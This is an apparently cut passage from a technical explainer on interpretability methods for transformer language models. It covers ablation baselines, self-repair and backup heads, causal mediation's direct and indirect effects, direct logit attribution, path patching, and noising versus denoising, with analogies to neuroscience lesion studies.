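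A component that lowers one metric may be useful on another. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) reports ablating the six heads that its score ranked highest for a classifier's correct positive answers. The classifier then got 257 fewer positive cases right, but 50 more negative ones. Li and Janson note that a model may do somewhat worse on one kind of prompt in exchange for doing better on others. Removing a component can still be worthwhile for a particular use. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) describes a search for "detrimental" heads in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The aim was to improve CLIP's image representations by ablating those heads.

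The choice of baseline alone can also make an effect negative. Suppose the metric is $y = 3a$, where $a$ is the component's activation, and $a$ averages 9 but is 8 on the current prompt. Mean ablation raises $y$ from 24 to 27, an effect of −3, while zero ablation gives an effect of +24. The component still raises $y$ on this prompt, but by less than it does on average.

Some metrics cannot show that removing a component improved the model. The KL divergence from the intact model's predictions is zero when the predictions stay the same and positive otherwise, so every change counts as damage. Li and Janson still prefer it because they want to explain everything the model does on a task, including the parts that lower its performance. Mueller and colleagues use two scores for circuits. One favours components that raise performance, and the other favours any component with a strong effect, including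 a harmful one.

### When removal changes nothing

A near-zero effect from removing a component is poor evidence that the model doesn't use it. Another component may do the same job. Later components may also change their output to make up for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair. In small transformers that could follow either a hierarchical or a linear rule, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compares ablating attention heads one at a time with ablating all of them. When a model had two or more heads associated with the hierarchical rule, ablating them all tended to have a larger effect than ablating them one at a time.

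The measurement can also hide an effect. Mean ablation doesn't change a component whose output is constant, and positive and negative effects on different prompts may cancel when averaged. Accuracy can also stay the same when an ablation has an effect. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small got 0% of arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% right on the copying task, where an ablation could make the right answer considerably less likely without changing which answer ranked first. Ablations did change the log-probability of the right answer on both tasks.

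### Lesions and sudden silencing in brains

Neuroscientists have used removal to study function for much longer, and they have tested one of its main assumptions. They can silence a brain area for a few hours with a drug or destroy it permanently. If the effect of removal reflected only what the area does, both methods should impair the same abilities.

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found that temporarily silencing a brain area and permanently damaging it can have different effects. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When they silenced part of the motor cortex in five trained rats with the drug muscimol, the rats performed the skill very badly. Yet rats with permanent damage to the motor cortex could still perform it when tested five to ten days later, without any practice in between. One rat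 went through both procedures. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the senior researcher, Bence Ölveczky, had accidentally damaged its motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area to see the effect. Ten days later, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

Experiments on zebra finches suggested an explanation. A brain area called Nif excites another area, HVC, which controls the timing of the bird's song. When Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif, the birds sang badly, much like birds with no HVC. But after permanent damage to Nif, birds sang almost normally as soon as they resumed singing two days later. To see what happened in between, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped immediately and its pattern during song changed. Both recovered over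 the next few days, along with the song. A computer simulation in which HVC neurons adjusted their own excitability produced a similar recovery.

The song therefore did not depend on information from Nif. HVC could produce it alone, but not immediately after losing its usual input. Otchy and colleagues call an area permissive if a behaviour needs its activity at that moment but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if the area supplies essential information or computation.

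The same thing can happen in a neural network. Suppose a later neuron computes

$$y = \max(0,\; s + c - 10)$$

where $s$ is a positive number that depends on the prompt, and $c$ comes from a component that is 10 on every prompt. In the intact model, $y = s$. With $c$ set to zero, $y$ is 0 whenever $s$ is below 10, so the information in $s$ no longer gets through. The component that supplies $c$ carries none of that information, yet zeroing it disrupts the neuron that passes it on. Mean ablation keeps $c$ at 10 and has no effect. A large effect under zero ablation and a small one under mean ablation is therefore what a permissive component would produce.

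The comparison is limited because a brain can readjust over several days and a model with fixed weights cannot, so every ablation of such a model resembles the sudden silencing. Retraining the model after the ablation would let it adjust, but the result would describe a different model. Li and Janson raise a similar objection to dropout, a training method that randomly sets components to zero. Dropout would make zero a familiar, neutral value, but it would also encourage the model to spread the same computation over many components.

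Recovery after a permanent lesion can mislead in the opposite direction. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* gives two possible explanations for recovery: the area was never directly involved, or another area took over. Otchy and colleagues made the second less likely by withholding practice, but an area that already does the same job would not need practice to take over. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, describes two areas of the primate brain that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Destroying either one causes only temporary problems, but destroying both causes lasting ones. Someone who studied only single permanent lesions might wrongly conclude that neither area is involved.

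### Why researchers still ablate single components

Despite these problems, ablating one component at a time measures the effect of a real intervention, so it avoids the approximation error of attribution patching. It is also the right measurement for someone who plans to switch the component off. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation to find out what happens when a group of heads is completely turned off. The versions of mean ablation tested in the paper often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper treats a large effect only as evidence of necessity under complete removal.

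The method also takes little compute on small models. Huang's full set of experiments on GPT-2 small took 199 seconds on an ordinary processor. Researchers can therefore run controls that rule out some of the alternative explanations.

Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half of the copying data and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads matched the chosen five. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so the effects were a stable property of the model on this task.

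Random controls can also show that a result is weaker than it looks. In the study of grammatical agreement, mean ablation of the chosen units lowered performance by 7.88%, but mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.82%. Most of the 7.88% drop could be the general effect of ablating that many units.

A second control is to test the same components on an unrelated task. Huang's five heads also mattered for arithmetic. Their average effect was 0.139 larger on copying than on arithmetic, which was not a statistically significant advantage over random heads, and the difference shrank to 0.056 in a larger experiment. The heads are necessary for copying in GPT-2 small, but there is little evidence that they specialise in it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports a similar problem with circuits made of heads and MLP layers. When the researchers chose the components with integrated gradients,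 ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific.

The effect of removing one component can also indicate what a larger removal would do. In the small transformers that could follow a hierarchical or a linear rule, ablating single heads generally changed the behaviour in the same direction as ablating all the attention heads, but by less. But Mueller and colleagues found that measuring each connection's effect exactly, by patching one connection at a time, did not always identify the best circuits. This may be partly because they used fewer prompts for this slow method. They also suggest that the separate effects of several connections may not predict the effect of removing them together.

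## Why can a component's direct effect differ from the effect of removing it?

Ablation measures a component's total effect, because all later components recompute their outputs in response. The direct effect is how much the component's own output changes the metric when later components keep their original values. The two effects can differ greatly and sometimes have opposite signs.

### Effects that pass through a mediator

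This distinction comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians used in medicine long before researchers applied it to neural networks. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked when a study can separate an exposure's direct effect on a disease from its indirect effects. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave the example of a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. The aspirin also affects the disease, so it is an intermediate variable, or mediator, between the drug and the disease.

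Let $Y(x, z)$ be a patient's outcome with treatment $x$ and aspirin intake $z$, and let $Z(x)$ be the amount of aspirin the patient would take under treatment $x$. With 1 for the drug and 0 for no drug, the total effect (TE), natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(1, Z(1)) - Y(0, Z(0))$$

$$\mathrm{NDE} = Y(1, Z(0)) - Y(0, Z(0))$$

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(0, Z(1)) - Y(0, Z(0))$$

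The direct effect is the change in outcome when a patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have without the drug. The indirect effect is the change when the patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have with it. Researchers usually average each effect over many patients. According to *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010), Robins and Greenland had already defined this direct effect, which they called the "pure direct effect", and Pearl renamed it "natural".

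Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because it is measured with aspirin held at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect is measured with aspirin fixed at one chosen level for everybody, so it is not zero if that level is high enough for the drug to work.

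The quantity $Y(1, Z(0))$ is the outcome for a patient who takes the drug but has the aspirin intake they would have had without it. As Robins and Richardson explain, observing it would mean withholding the drug, recording the aspirin intake, returning the patient to their earlier state, and then giving the drug with that same intake. Nobody can do this with people, but it is easy with a neural network because researchers can run it on the same prompt repeatedly.

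### Why the parts may not add up

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but not in general. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks the disease together with them, and neither has any effect without the other. The simplest version is $Y = xz$ with $Z(x) = x$, where $x$ is the drug, $z$ is the activated proteins and $Y$ is the outcome. Giving the drug has a direct effect of $1 \times 0 - 0 = 0$ and an indirect effect of $0 \times 1 - 0 = 0$, but a total effect of 1.

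Withdrawing the drug from a treated patient gives a different pattern. The direct effect is now $0 \times 1 - 1 = -1$, the indirect effect is $1 \times 0 - 1 = -1$, and the total is also $-1$, so the parts add up to twice the total. In both directions, the discrepancy is an interaction between the treatment and the mediator:

$$\mathrm{TE} - \mathrm{NDE} - \mathrm{NIE} = Y(1, Z(1)) - Y(0, Z(1)) - Y(1, Z(0)) + Y(0, Z(0))$$

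*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls the expression on the right the "mediated interaction effect". It is zero when the effect of the treatment doesn't depend on the level of the mediator.

The total effect still splits exactly into direct and indirect parts if we measure the indirect part after changing the treatment. Subtracting the natural direct effect from the total effect leaves $Y(1, Z(1)) - Y(1, Z(0))$, which *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the total natural indirect effect. It equals the NIE defined above only when there is no interaction.

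In a transformer, the final residual stream is a sum, so if the final normalisation scale stays fixed, a component's own contribution to a logit and the contributions of later components add, however nonlinear the later components are. The contributions interact when the scale changes, or when the metric is a probability instead of a logit.

### The first use on language models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this framework to language models to study gender bias. Their treatment was an edit to the prompt, and their mediators were neurons and attention heads. Given "The nurse said that", one model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or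 about 93.

To measure the indirect effect through a head, Vig and colleagues kept the original prompt but gave the head the attention weights it had on the edited prompt. In GPT-2 small, changing ten heads this way matched the effect of changing all 144. The direct and indirect effects of the heads added up to roughly the total effect, which the researchers had not expected from such a nonlinear model.

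Neurons behaved very differently. The separate indirect effects of all the neurons in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, but changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another. The metric may account for some of the gap, because it uses a ratio of probabilities, and changes that add in logits multiply in that ratio. If ten neurons each raised the logit difference by 0.5, each alone would raise the ratio by 65%, but all ten together would multiply it by about 148. Vig and colleagues report that their findings held with other metrics, though those also used probabilities.

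For Vig and colleagues, the prompt is the treatment, so the effect of patching one neuron and letting the rest of the model recompute is an indirect effect of the prompt. From here on, we ask about the neuron itself, so the change to the neuron is the treatment, the later components are the mediators, and the same number is the neuron's total effect.

### A backup and an early component

Suppose a component with activation $a$ writes directly to the output, and a later component $k$ makes up most of any shortfall:

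$$y = a + k, \qquad k = 0.8\,(1 - a)$$

In the intact model $a = 1$, so $k = 0$ and $y = 1$. The table shows what happens when a researcher lowers $a$ to 0, changes only $k$, or does both.

| Situation | $a$ | $k$ | $y$ | Change in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Direct effect: $a$ changes, $k$ stays fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Indirect effect: $a$ stays fixed, $k$ responds | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | +0.8 |
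| Total effect: $a$ changes and $k$ responds | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

These effects are the new value minus the old one, so a removal that lowers the metric has a negative effect. The component produced the whole output in the intact model, yet removing it reduces that output by only a fifth. Philosophers call this pattern preemption.

Conversely, an early component can have no direct effect even though removing it changes the output. Let $e$ be its activation, let a later component copy it so that $r = e$, and let $y = 3r$. Lowering $e$ from 1 to 0 has a direct effect of 0, because $e$ does not appear in the formula for $y$. The total effect is −3, and all of it passes through $r$.

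Wang and colleagues found such components in the John and Mary task. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small, which they call S-inhibition heads, carry information about the repeated name. Later heads use this information to attend to the other name instead, which they copy to the output. When Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with ones carrying the opposite information, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred the wrong name. A search based only on direct effects would have missed these four heads, because the heads with large direct effects were all in the last three layers.

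### How researchers measure a direct effect

The quickest method is direct logit attribution, which needs a single ordinary run of the model. A researcher saves the component's output vector $c_i$ at the final position and the factor $S$ by which the final normalisation divides the stream. The component's score for a token $t$ is then

$$\mathrm{DLA}_i = \frac{w_t \cdot c_i}{S}$$

where $w_t$ is the row for that token in the final matrix. For the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", $w_t$ becomes the difference between the two rows. If the product of that difference with $c_i$ is 6 and $S$ is 4, the component contributes 1.5 to the logit difference.

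The scores of all the components add up to the logit, apart from constant terms. To score a component, the method compares its output with zero while holding everything else, including the normalisation scale, at its value in the run. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the method as an extension of the logit lens, a technique that converts the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer into predictions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) further splits each head's score among the earlier tokens from which the head took its information.

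Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, measures the influence of one head on a chosen receiver. The receiver may be the final residual stream or the input of another head. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a changed one, and save the activations of both runs.
2. Return to the original prompt, give the chosen head its activation from the changed prompt, and fix all the other heads at their original activations.
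3. Run the model with these settings, letting the MLP layers and normalisation recompute.
4. Record the value that the receiver would take in this run.
5. Run the model once more on the original prompt, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.

When the receiver is the final residual stream, the resulting change in the logits is the head's direct effect. Here, "direct" means that the influence doesn't pass through another attention head, though it may pass through MLP layers.

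Path patching can disagree with direct logit attribution when it recomputes later MLP layers. Suppose a logit is $y = a + m + k$, where $a$ is the component's direct contribution, a later MLP layer contributes $m = -0.3a$, and a later head contributes $k = 0.4(1 - a)$. When $a$ falls from 1 to 0, direct logit attribution gives an effect of −1. Path patching recomputes the MLP layer but holds the head fixed, and gives −0.7. Ablation recomputes both, and gives −0.3.

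Attribution graphs apply the idea to every pair of parts at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) builds a replacement model by swapping the MLP layers for a transcoder, a network trained to imitate those layers with more interpretable features. The *circuit-tracer* library computes the graph's edges. Each edge is the direct effect of an active feature, an input token or an error term on another feature or an output logit. The error terms are the part of the MLP layers' output that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

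According to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the method, the graph keeps the attention patterns and normalisation scales from the original run, which makes the interactions between features linear. An edge can therefore pass through attention heads, but only along the patterns from that run. The graph leaves out any influence a feature has on where a head attends, which is how the S-inhibition heads have most of their effect.

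| Method | What stays fixed | What can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | All other components and the final scale | Nothing |
| Path patching to the output | All other attention heads | MLP layers and normalisation |
| Edge of an attribution graph | Attention patterns, normalisation scales and features between the two ends | Information moving along the fixed patterns |
| Ablation | The prompt and earlier components | Everything downstream |

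A direct effect therefore depends on what counts as a separate component.

### The discovery of backup heads

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had missed any heads. In the John and Mary task, three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output and have the largest positive direct effects. They replaced the activations of all three heads with their averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the task to fail.

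They then repeated path patching on the damaged model and found other heads that now contributed directly to the answer. They selected the eight strongest and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally and one favoured the wrong name. The two heads that normally oppose the right answer also became less negative after the damage, and one began to support the answer.

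*Copy Suppression*, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to those two opposing heads. When the model is already about to predict a name, these heads normally attend to that name and reduce its logit. When the three name movers are removed, the opposing heads attend to the name less and so suppress it less. The backup heads also compensate, but they do so by attending to the name more and adding to its logit.

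Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from dropout, which encourages redundancy. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in language models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They studied factual recall and ablated whole attention layers instead of single heads. When they removed one layer, another compensated, and usually only a few later layers responded. They also found that late MLP layers tend to reduce the logit of the most likely token, much as the opposing heads do.

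### How common and how complete is self-repair?

These studies used narrow tasks, so they could not show how common self-repair is on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested this with resample ablation of one attention head at a time, drawing the replacements from unrelated text. For the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from the Pile, the dataset on which it was trained. They defined self-repair as

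$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it reduces this contribution to about zero but lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. In the language of mediation analysis, this is the total natural indirect effect: the response of the later parts of the model, measured after the head has changed.

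Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across several model families and sizes, especially for heads in later layers. The repair was incomplete on average, so ablation still lowered the logit, but the amount of repair varied greatly between tokens. For some heads in Pythia-410M, including one with a substantial direct effect, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the result of ablation. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

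This variation limits how well researchers can correct for self-repair. If later layers always restored 70% of a head's contribution, researchers could divide each ablation effect by 0.3 to recover the direct effect, but Rushing and Nanda found no such fixed fraction. They argue that self-repair does limited damage to circuit analysis, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and will usually stand out even after partial repair. Borderline heads are a greater problem, because whether they are included in a circuit may depend on how well the model compensates for them.

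### Repair without a backup

Some self-repair involves no other component at all. If an ablation makes the residual stream smaller, the final normalisation divides it by a smaller number, and everything still in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. When no later head or MLP layer responds, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

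where $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the ablation.

Even a small change in scale can matter, because it acts on the entire logit. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If ablating the head removes that contribution and makes $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$. Without the change in scale, the logit would have fallen by 0.5, so the 2% change offsets 38% of the head's direct effect.

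In Pythia models, the attention and MLP layers at the same depth work in parallel, so only the final normalisation remains after a head in the last layer, and ablating that head isolates the normalisation's response. Rushing and Nanda ablated one such head in Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The normalisation scale shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct effect had also been to raise it.

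Across models, normalisation repaired around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, because self-repair as a fraction of the direct effect often takes extreme values and they had to cap it between 0 and 100% on each token. They recommend either freezing the normalisation scale during the experiment or avoiding zero ablation.

Normalisation can't explain the backup name movers, though. Rescaling amplifies whatever a head already writes, whereas these heads change where they attend. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) provides further evidence that backups respond to the loss of particular heads. After the three primary heads were removed, its method ranked backup heads with a score of about 0.94, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The paper then tested 16 other sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets because removing them did similar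 damage to the task. The average score for these was 0.40. Freezing the normalisation scale made the backups easier to identify, the opposite of what we would expect if rescaling had produced them.

### Backups that were already active

A later component that offsets an ablation may have been inactive beforehand, or it may already have been cancelling part of the removed component's output. These two cases can produce the same measured effects. If we change the earlier example to $k = -0.8a$, the intact model has $a = 1$, $k = -0.8$ and $y = 0.2$. Removing $a$ still has a direct effect of −1, an indirect effect of +0.8 and a total effect of −0.2. But the later component contributed 0 to the intact model in the earlier example and contributes −0.8 here, so after the ablation it stops subtracting from the output rather than replacing what was lost.

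Much of the repair by neurons comes from weaker suppression of the correct answer. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and found the neuron that repaired the most on each token. Usually this neuron had been lowering the correct logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. A few neurons often did much of the repair, but they varied between prompts. No neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of the tokens.

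Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of removing these neurons, the researchers changed their signal by degrees. A dose $\lambda$ of +1 meant the normal activation, −1 meant the activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 was halfway between. They then measured how much each later neuron or other direction $r$ supported the answer at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

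$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the later component supports the answer more as the original signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. In the John and Mary task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

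A straight line is good evidence that the component doesn't stay inactive until the damage passes some threshold. It doesn't by itself show that the component opposed the answer before the damage, since $k = 0.8(1 - a)$ is also a straight line. Showing that requires measuring the component's contribution in the intact model, which was negative for the main example in each of the four models. Ahmad and colleagues chose which directions to study by looking for words about truth and falsity in the directions' weights, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for components in general.

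They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation, far less than one might expect from Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures have different denominators, and the interventions also differed. Replacing the activations of one or two neurons with their values on a matched statement probably changes the size of the residual stream less than replacing a whole head's output with one from unrelated text.

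The evidence gives little support to the idea that models learn backups to survive damage. Rushing and Nanda note that on ordinary text the backup name movers sometimes copy names without any ablation. When the researchers gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups copied names in the John and Mary task too. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the earlier heads usually remove it once they have copied the name. Training has given the later heads a useful ability, but their role as backups may be a side effect of the order in which the heads act.

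Rushing and Nanda connect this with the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines a prediction of the next token and doesn't redo what earlier layers have already done. They also found heads that contribute less when a copy of their own output is added to their input. But the hypothesis doesn't cover every component. For example, heads that attend to the previous token did not seem to have backups.

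### When later components erase earlier output

The same opposition between components makes direct logit attribution misleading. The method assumes that whatever a component writes to the residual stream stays there until the end. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) shows that this assumption fails in a four-layer language model, where some components remove information that earlier ones wrote. The residual stream has limited room, so clearing a direction after use may free it for other information.

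Suppose an early head writes a vector that later layers use for another purpose, and the vector overlaps with the direction for "Paris". Direct logit attribution gives the head a score of +2. A later component then erases the vector and gets a score of −2. The early head appears to raise the "Paris" logit and the later component to lower it, although together they have no effect on it.

Both scores are correct as terms in the final sum, but they shouldn't be treated as separate influences on the prediction. Removing the early head leaves the later component with nothing to erase, so the logit doesn't change through this route. Removing only the later component leaves the vector in the stream and raises the logit by 2. Path patching lets MLP layers recompute but holds other heads fixed, so it detects the erasure if an MLP layer is responsible but misses it if another head is.

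Two components can have direct effects with opposite signs without the later one erasing the earlier one's output, since a third component might drive both. Rushing and Nanda therefore use the term "erasure" only when the earlier component causes the later one's response. A researcher can check this by ablating the earlier component and measuring whether the later one's direct effect moves towards zero.

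Direct logit attribution is also less reliable for components further from the output. Early components often write information that later layers must transform before it affects a token, and the final matrix may not read the untransformed information correctly. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

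## Why do noising and denoising give different answers?

Ablation and path patching start from an intact run and take something away, which researchers call noising. Activation patching can also start from a corrupted run and put something back, which they call denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two are not symmetric, and a component can score 1 on one and 0 on the other even though both use the same two prompts.

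### The two procedures

Denoising has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the component's activation.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, replacing the component's activation with the saved one.
4. Let everything downstream recompute, and measure how far the metric has moved towards its clean value.

Noising reverses the roles of the prompts. The researcher inserts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, which is now the host, and measures how far the metric falls towards its corrupted value. In both procedures, components that do not depend on the patched one keep their host-run values.

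To compare results across prompts, researchers usually divide by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$N = \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{noised}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}} \qquad D = \frac{M_{\text{denoised}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch did not change the metric, and a score of 1 means it moved the metric to the other run's value. In the earlier "Paris" and "Rome" example, the logit difference was +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. Noising the head lowered the clean run's logit difference to +1, so $N = 3/8 = 0.375$. Denoising the head raised the corrupted run's logit difference to −3, so $D = 1/8 = 0.125$.

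The divisor varies between papers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, divide the drop by the clean value alone, so the drop from +4 to +1 scores 75%. A score of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either answer.

### What the corrupted prompt already supplies

According to the documentation of *reward-lens*, noising measures necessity and denoising measures sufficiency. A denoising score of 1 means only that the component was enough to make up the difference between these two prompts. The corrupted run still supplies everything the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the text is English and asks for a location. The documentation's claim that denoising shows which components "alone flip the call" is therefore too strong.

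Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompts are random English words. Noising the head, the neuron or the initial vector of either word breaks the completion, so all four are necessary. Denoising the neuron restores the completion, but denoising the head does not, because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace".

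The neuron succeeds because its clean activation already reflects everything that happened before it, so denoising can give a late component a score of 1 and the earlier components it normally depends on a score of 0. Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising picks out a cross-section of the circuit. Restoring two paths, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to bring "Prize" back. But to keep "Prize" while noising everything else, a researcher must also leave the path from the head to the neuron clean.

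Changing the corrupted prompt can change these results. If only "Nobel" is replaced with a random word, the corrupted prompt still contains "Peace", so denoising the head now restores "Prize" and the head counts as sufficient. If only "Peace" is replaced, the head copies "Nobel" in both runs, so neither noising nor denoising it has any effect, even though the model depends on the head as much as before.

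Zhang and Nanda saw this in the John and Mary task. They counted a head as detected if its denoising effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they changed the second mention of the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three name mover heads. When they changed the first mention and the other name instead, they detected all three with almost all their methods.

### AND, OR and addition

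Let $A$ and $B$ be two parallel components that each have value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and let $M(A, B)$ be the metric. Noising $A$ lowers the metric by $M(1,1) - M(0,1)$, because $B$ stays at its clean value. Denoising $A$ raises the metric by $M(1,0) - M(0,0)$, because $B$ stays at its corrupted value.

| How the components combine | $M(1,1)$ | $M(0,1)$ | $M(1,0)$ | $M(0,0)$ | Noising $A$ | Denoising $A$ |
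|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR: either will do | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive: $(A + B)/2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

AND is like the lamp with two switches in series, and OR is like the lamp with two in parallel. When the components' effects add, each contributes the same amount regardless of the other, so noising and denoising give the same answer.

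Subtracting the second effect from the first gives

$$\text{noising} - \text{denoising} = M(1,1) - M(0,1) - M(1,0) + M(0,0)$$

This has the same form as the interaction between treatment and mediator in causal mediation analysis. It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for addition. The formula also holds for a component in a full network if $B$ is the choice of host prompt. For the head that scored 0.375 and 0.125, the interaction is 0.25, so the head has a larger effect when the rest of the model is also in its clean state.

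*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) makes the same split, writing the noising effect as a pure indirect effect plus an interaction. It proves that patching several components together adds interactions among every pair and larger group of them. Individual scores therefore may not predict the effect of patching a whole set, though researchers routinely use those scores to choose the set.

Redundancy can also make patching give different results from ablating a model's weights. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model, the effect of patching a component depends on how much the component's value differs between the two prompts, while the effect of ablating it depends on its value on one prompt, and neither quantity limits the other.

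A backup head acts like one side of an OR, so comparing noising with denoising can distinguish a backup that activates after damage from a component that opposed the answer all along. Suppose the output is $y = a + k$, where $a$ is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and $k$ is a later component that responds to $a$.

- For a backup, let $k = 0.8\max(0,\, s - a)$, where $s$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising $a$ lowers $y$ from 1 to 0.8, and denoising it raises $y$ from 0 to 1. The scores are 0.2 and 1.
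- For a component that always subtracts, let $k = -0.8a$. Then $y$ is 0.2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and patching $a$ in either direction moves it the whole way. Both scores are 1.

Noising lowers $y$ by 0.2 in both cases, but denoising raises $y$ by 1 in the first case and by 0.2 in the second.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built all three arrangements in a one-layer toy transformer with two attention heads. For AND and OR, each head outputs 1 when active, and $x$ is the sum of the two outputs. AND is $\max(0, x - 1)$, and OR is $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. For addition, they raised the second head's output to 1.5 and used $x$ itself as the output. Removing the first head then lowers the output from 2.5 to 1.5, and restoring it alone raises the output from 0 to 1.

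These functions show why attribution patching cannot compensate for the choice of direction. In the clean run, $x = 2$, and the slope is 1 for the AND function and 0 for the OR function, so gradients from that run miss both OR components, just as exact noising does. In the corrupted run, $x = 0$ and the slopes are reversed.

A greedy search, which removes connections one at a time and leaves out any whose removal makes little difference, does slightly better. Removing the first OR component it tests has no effect, so that component stays out, and the second then becomes essential. Chen and colleagues found that this method kept one of the two, and that the search order determined which.

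### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

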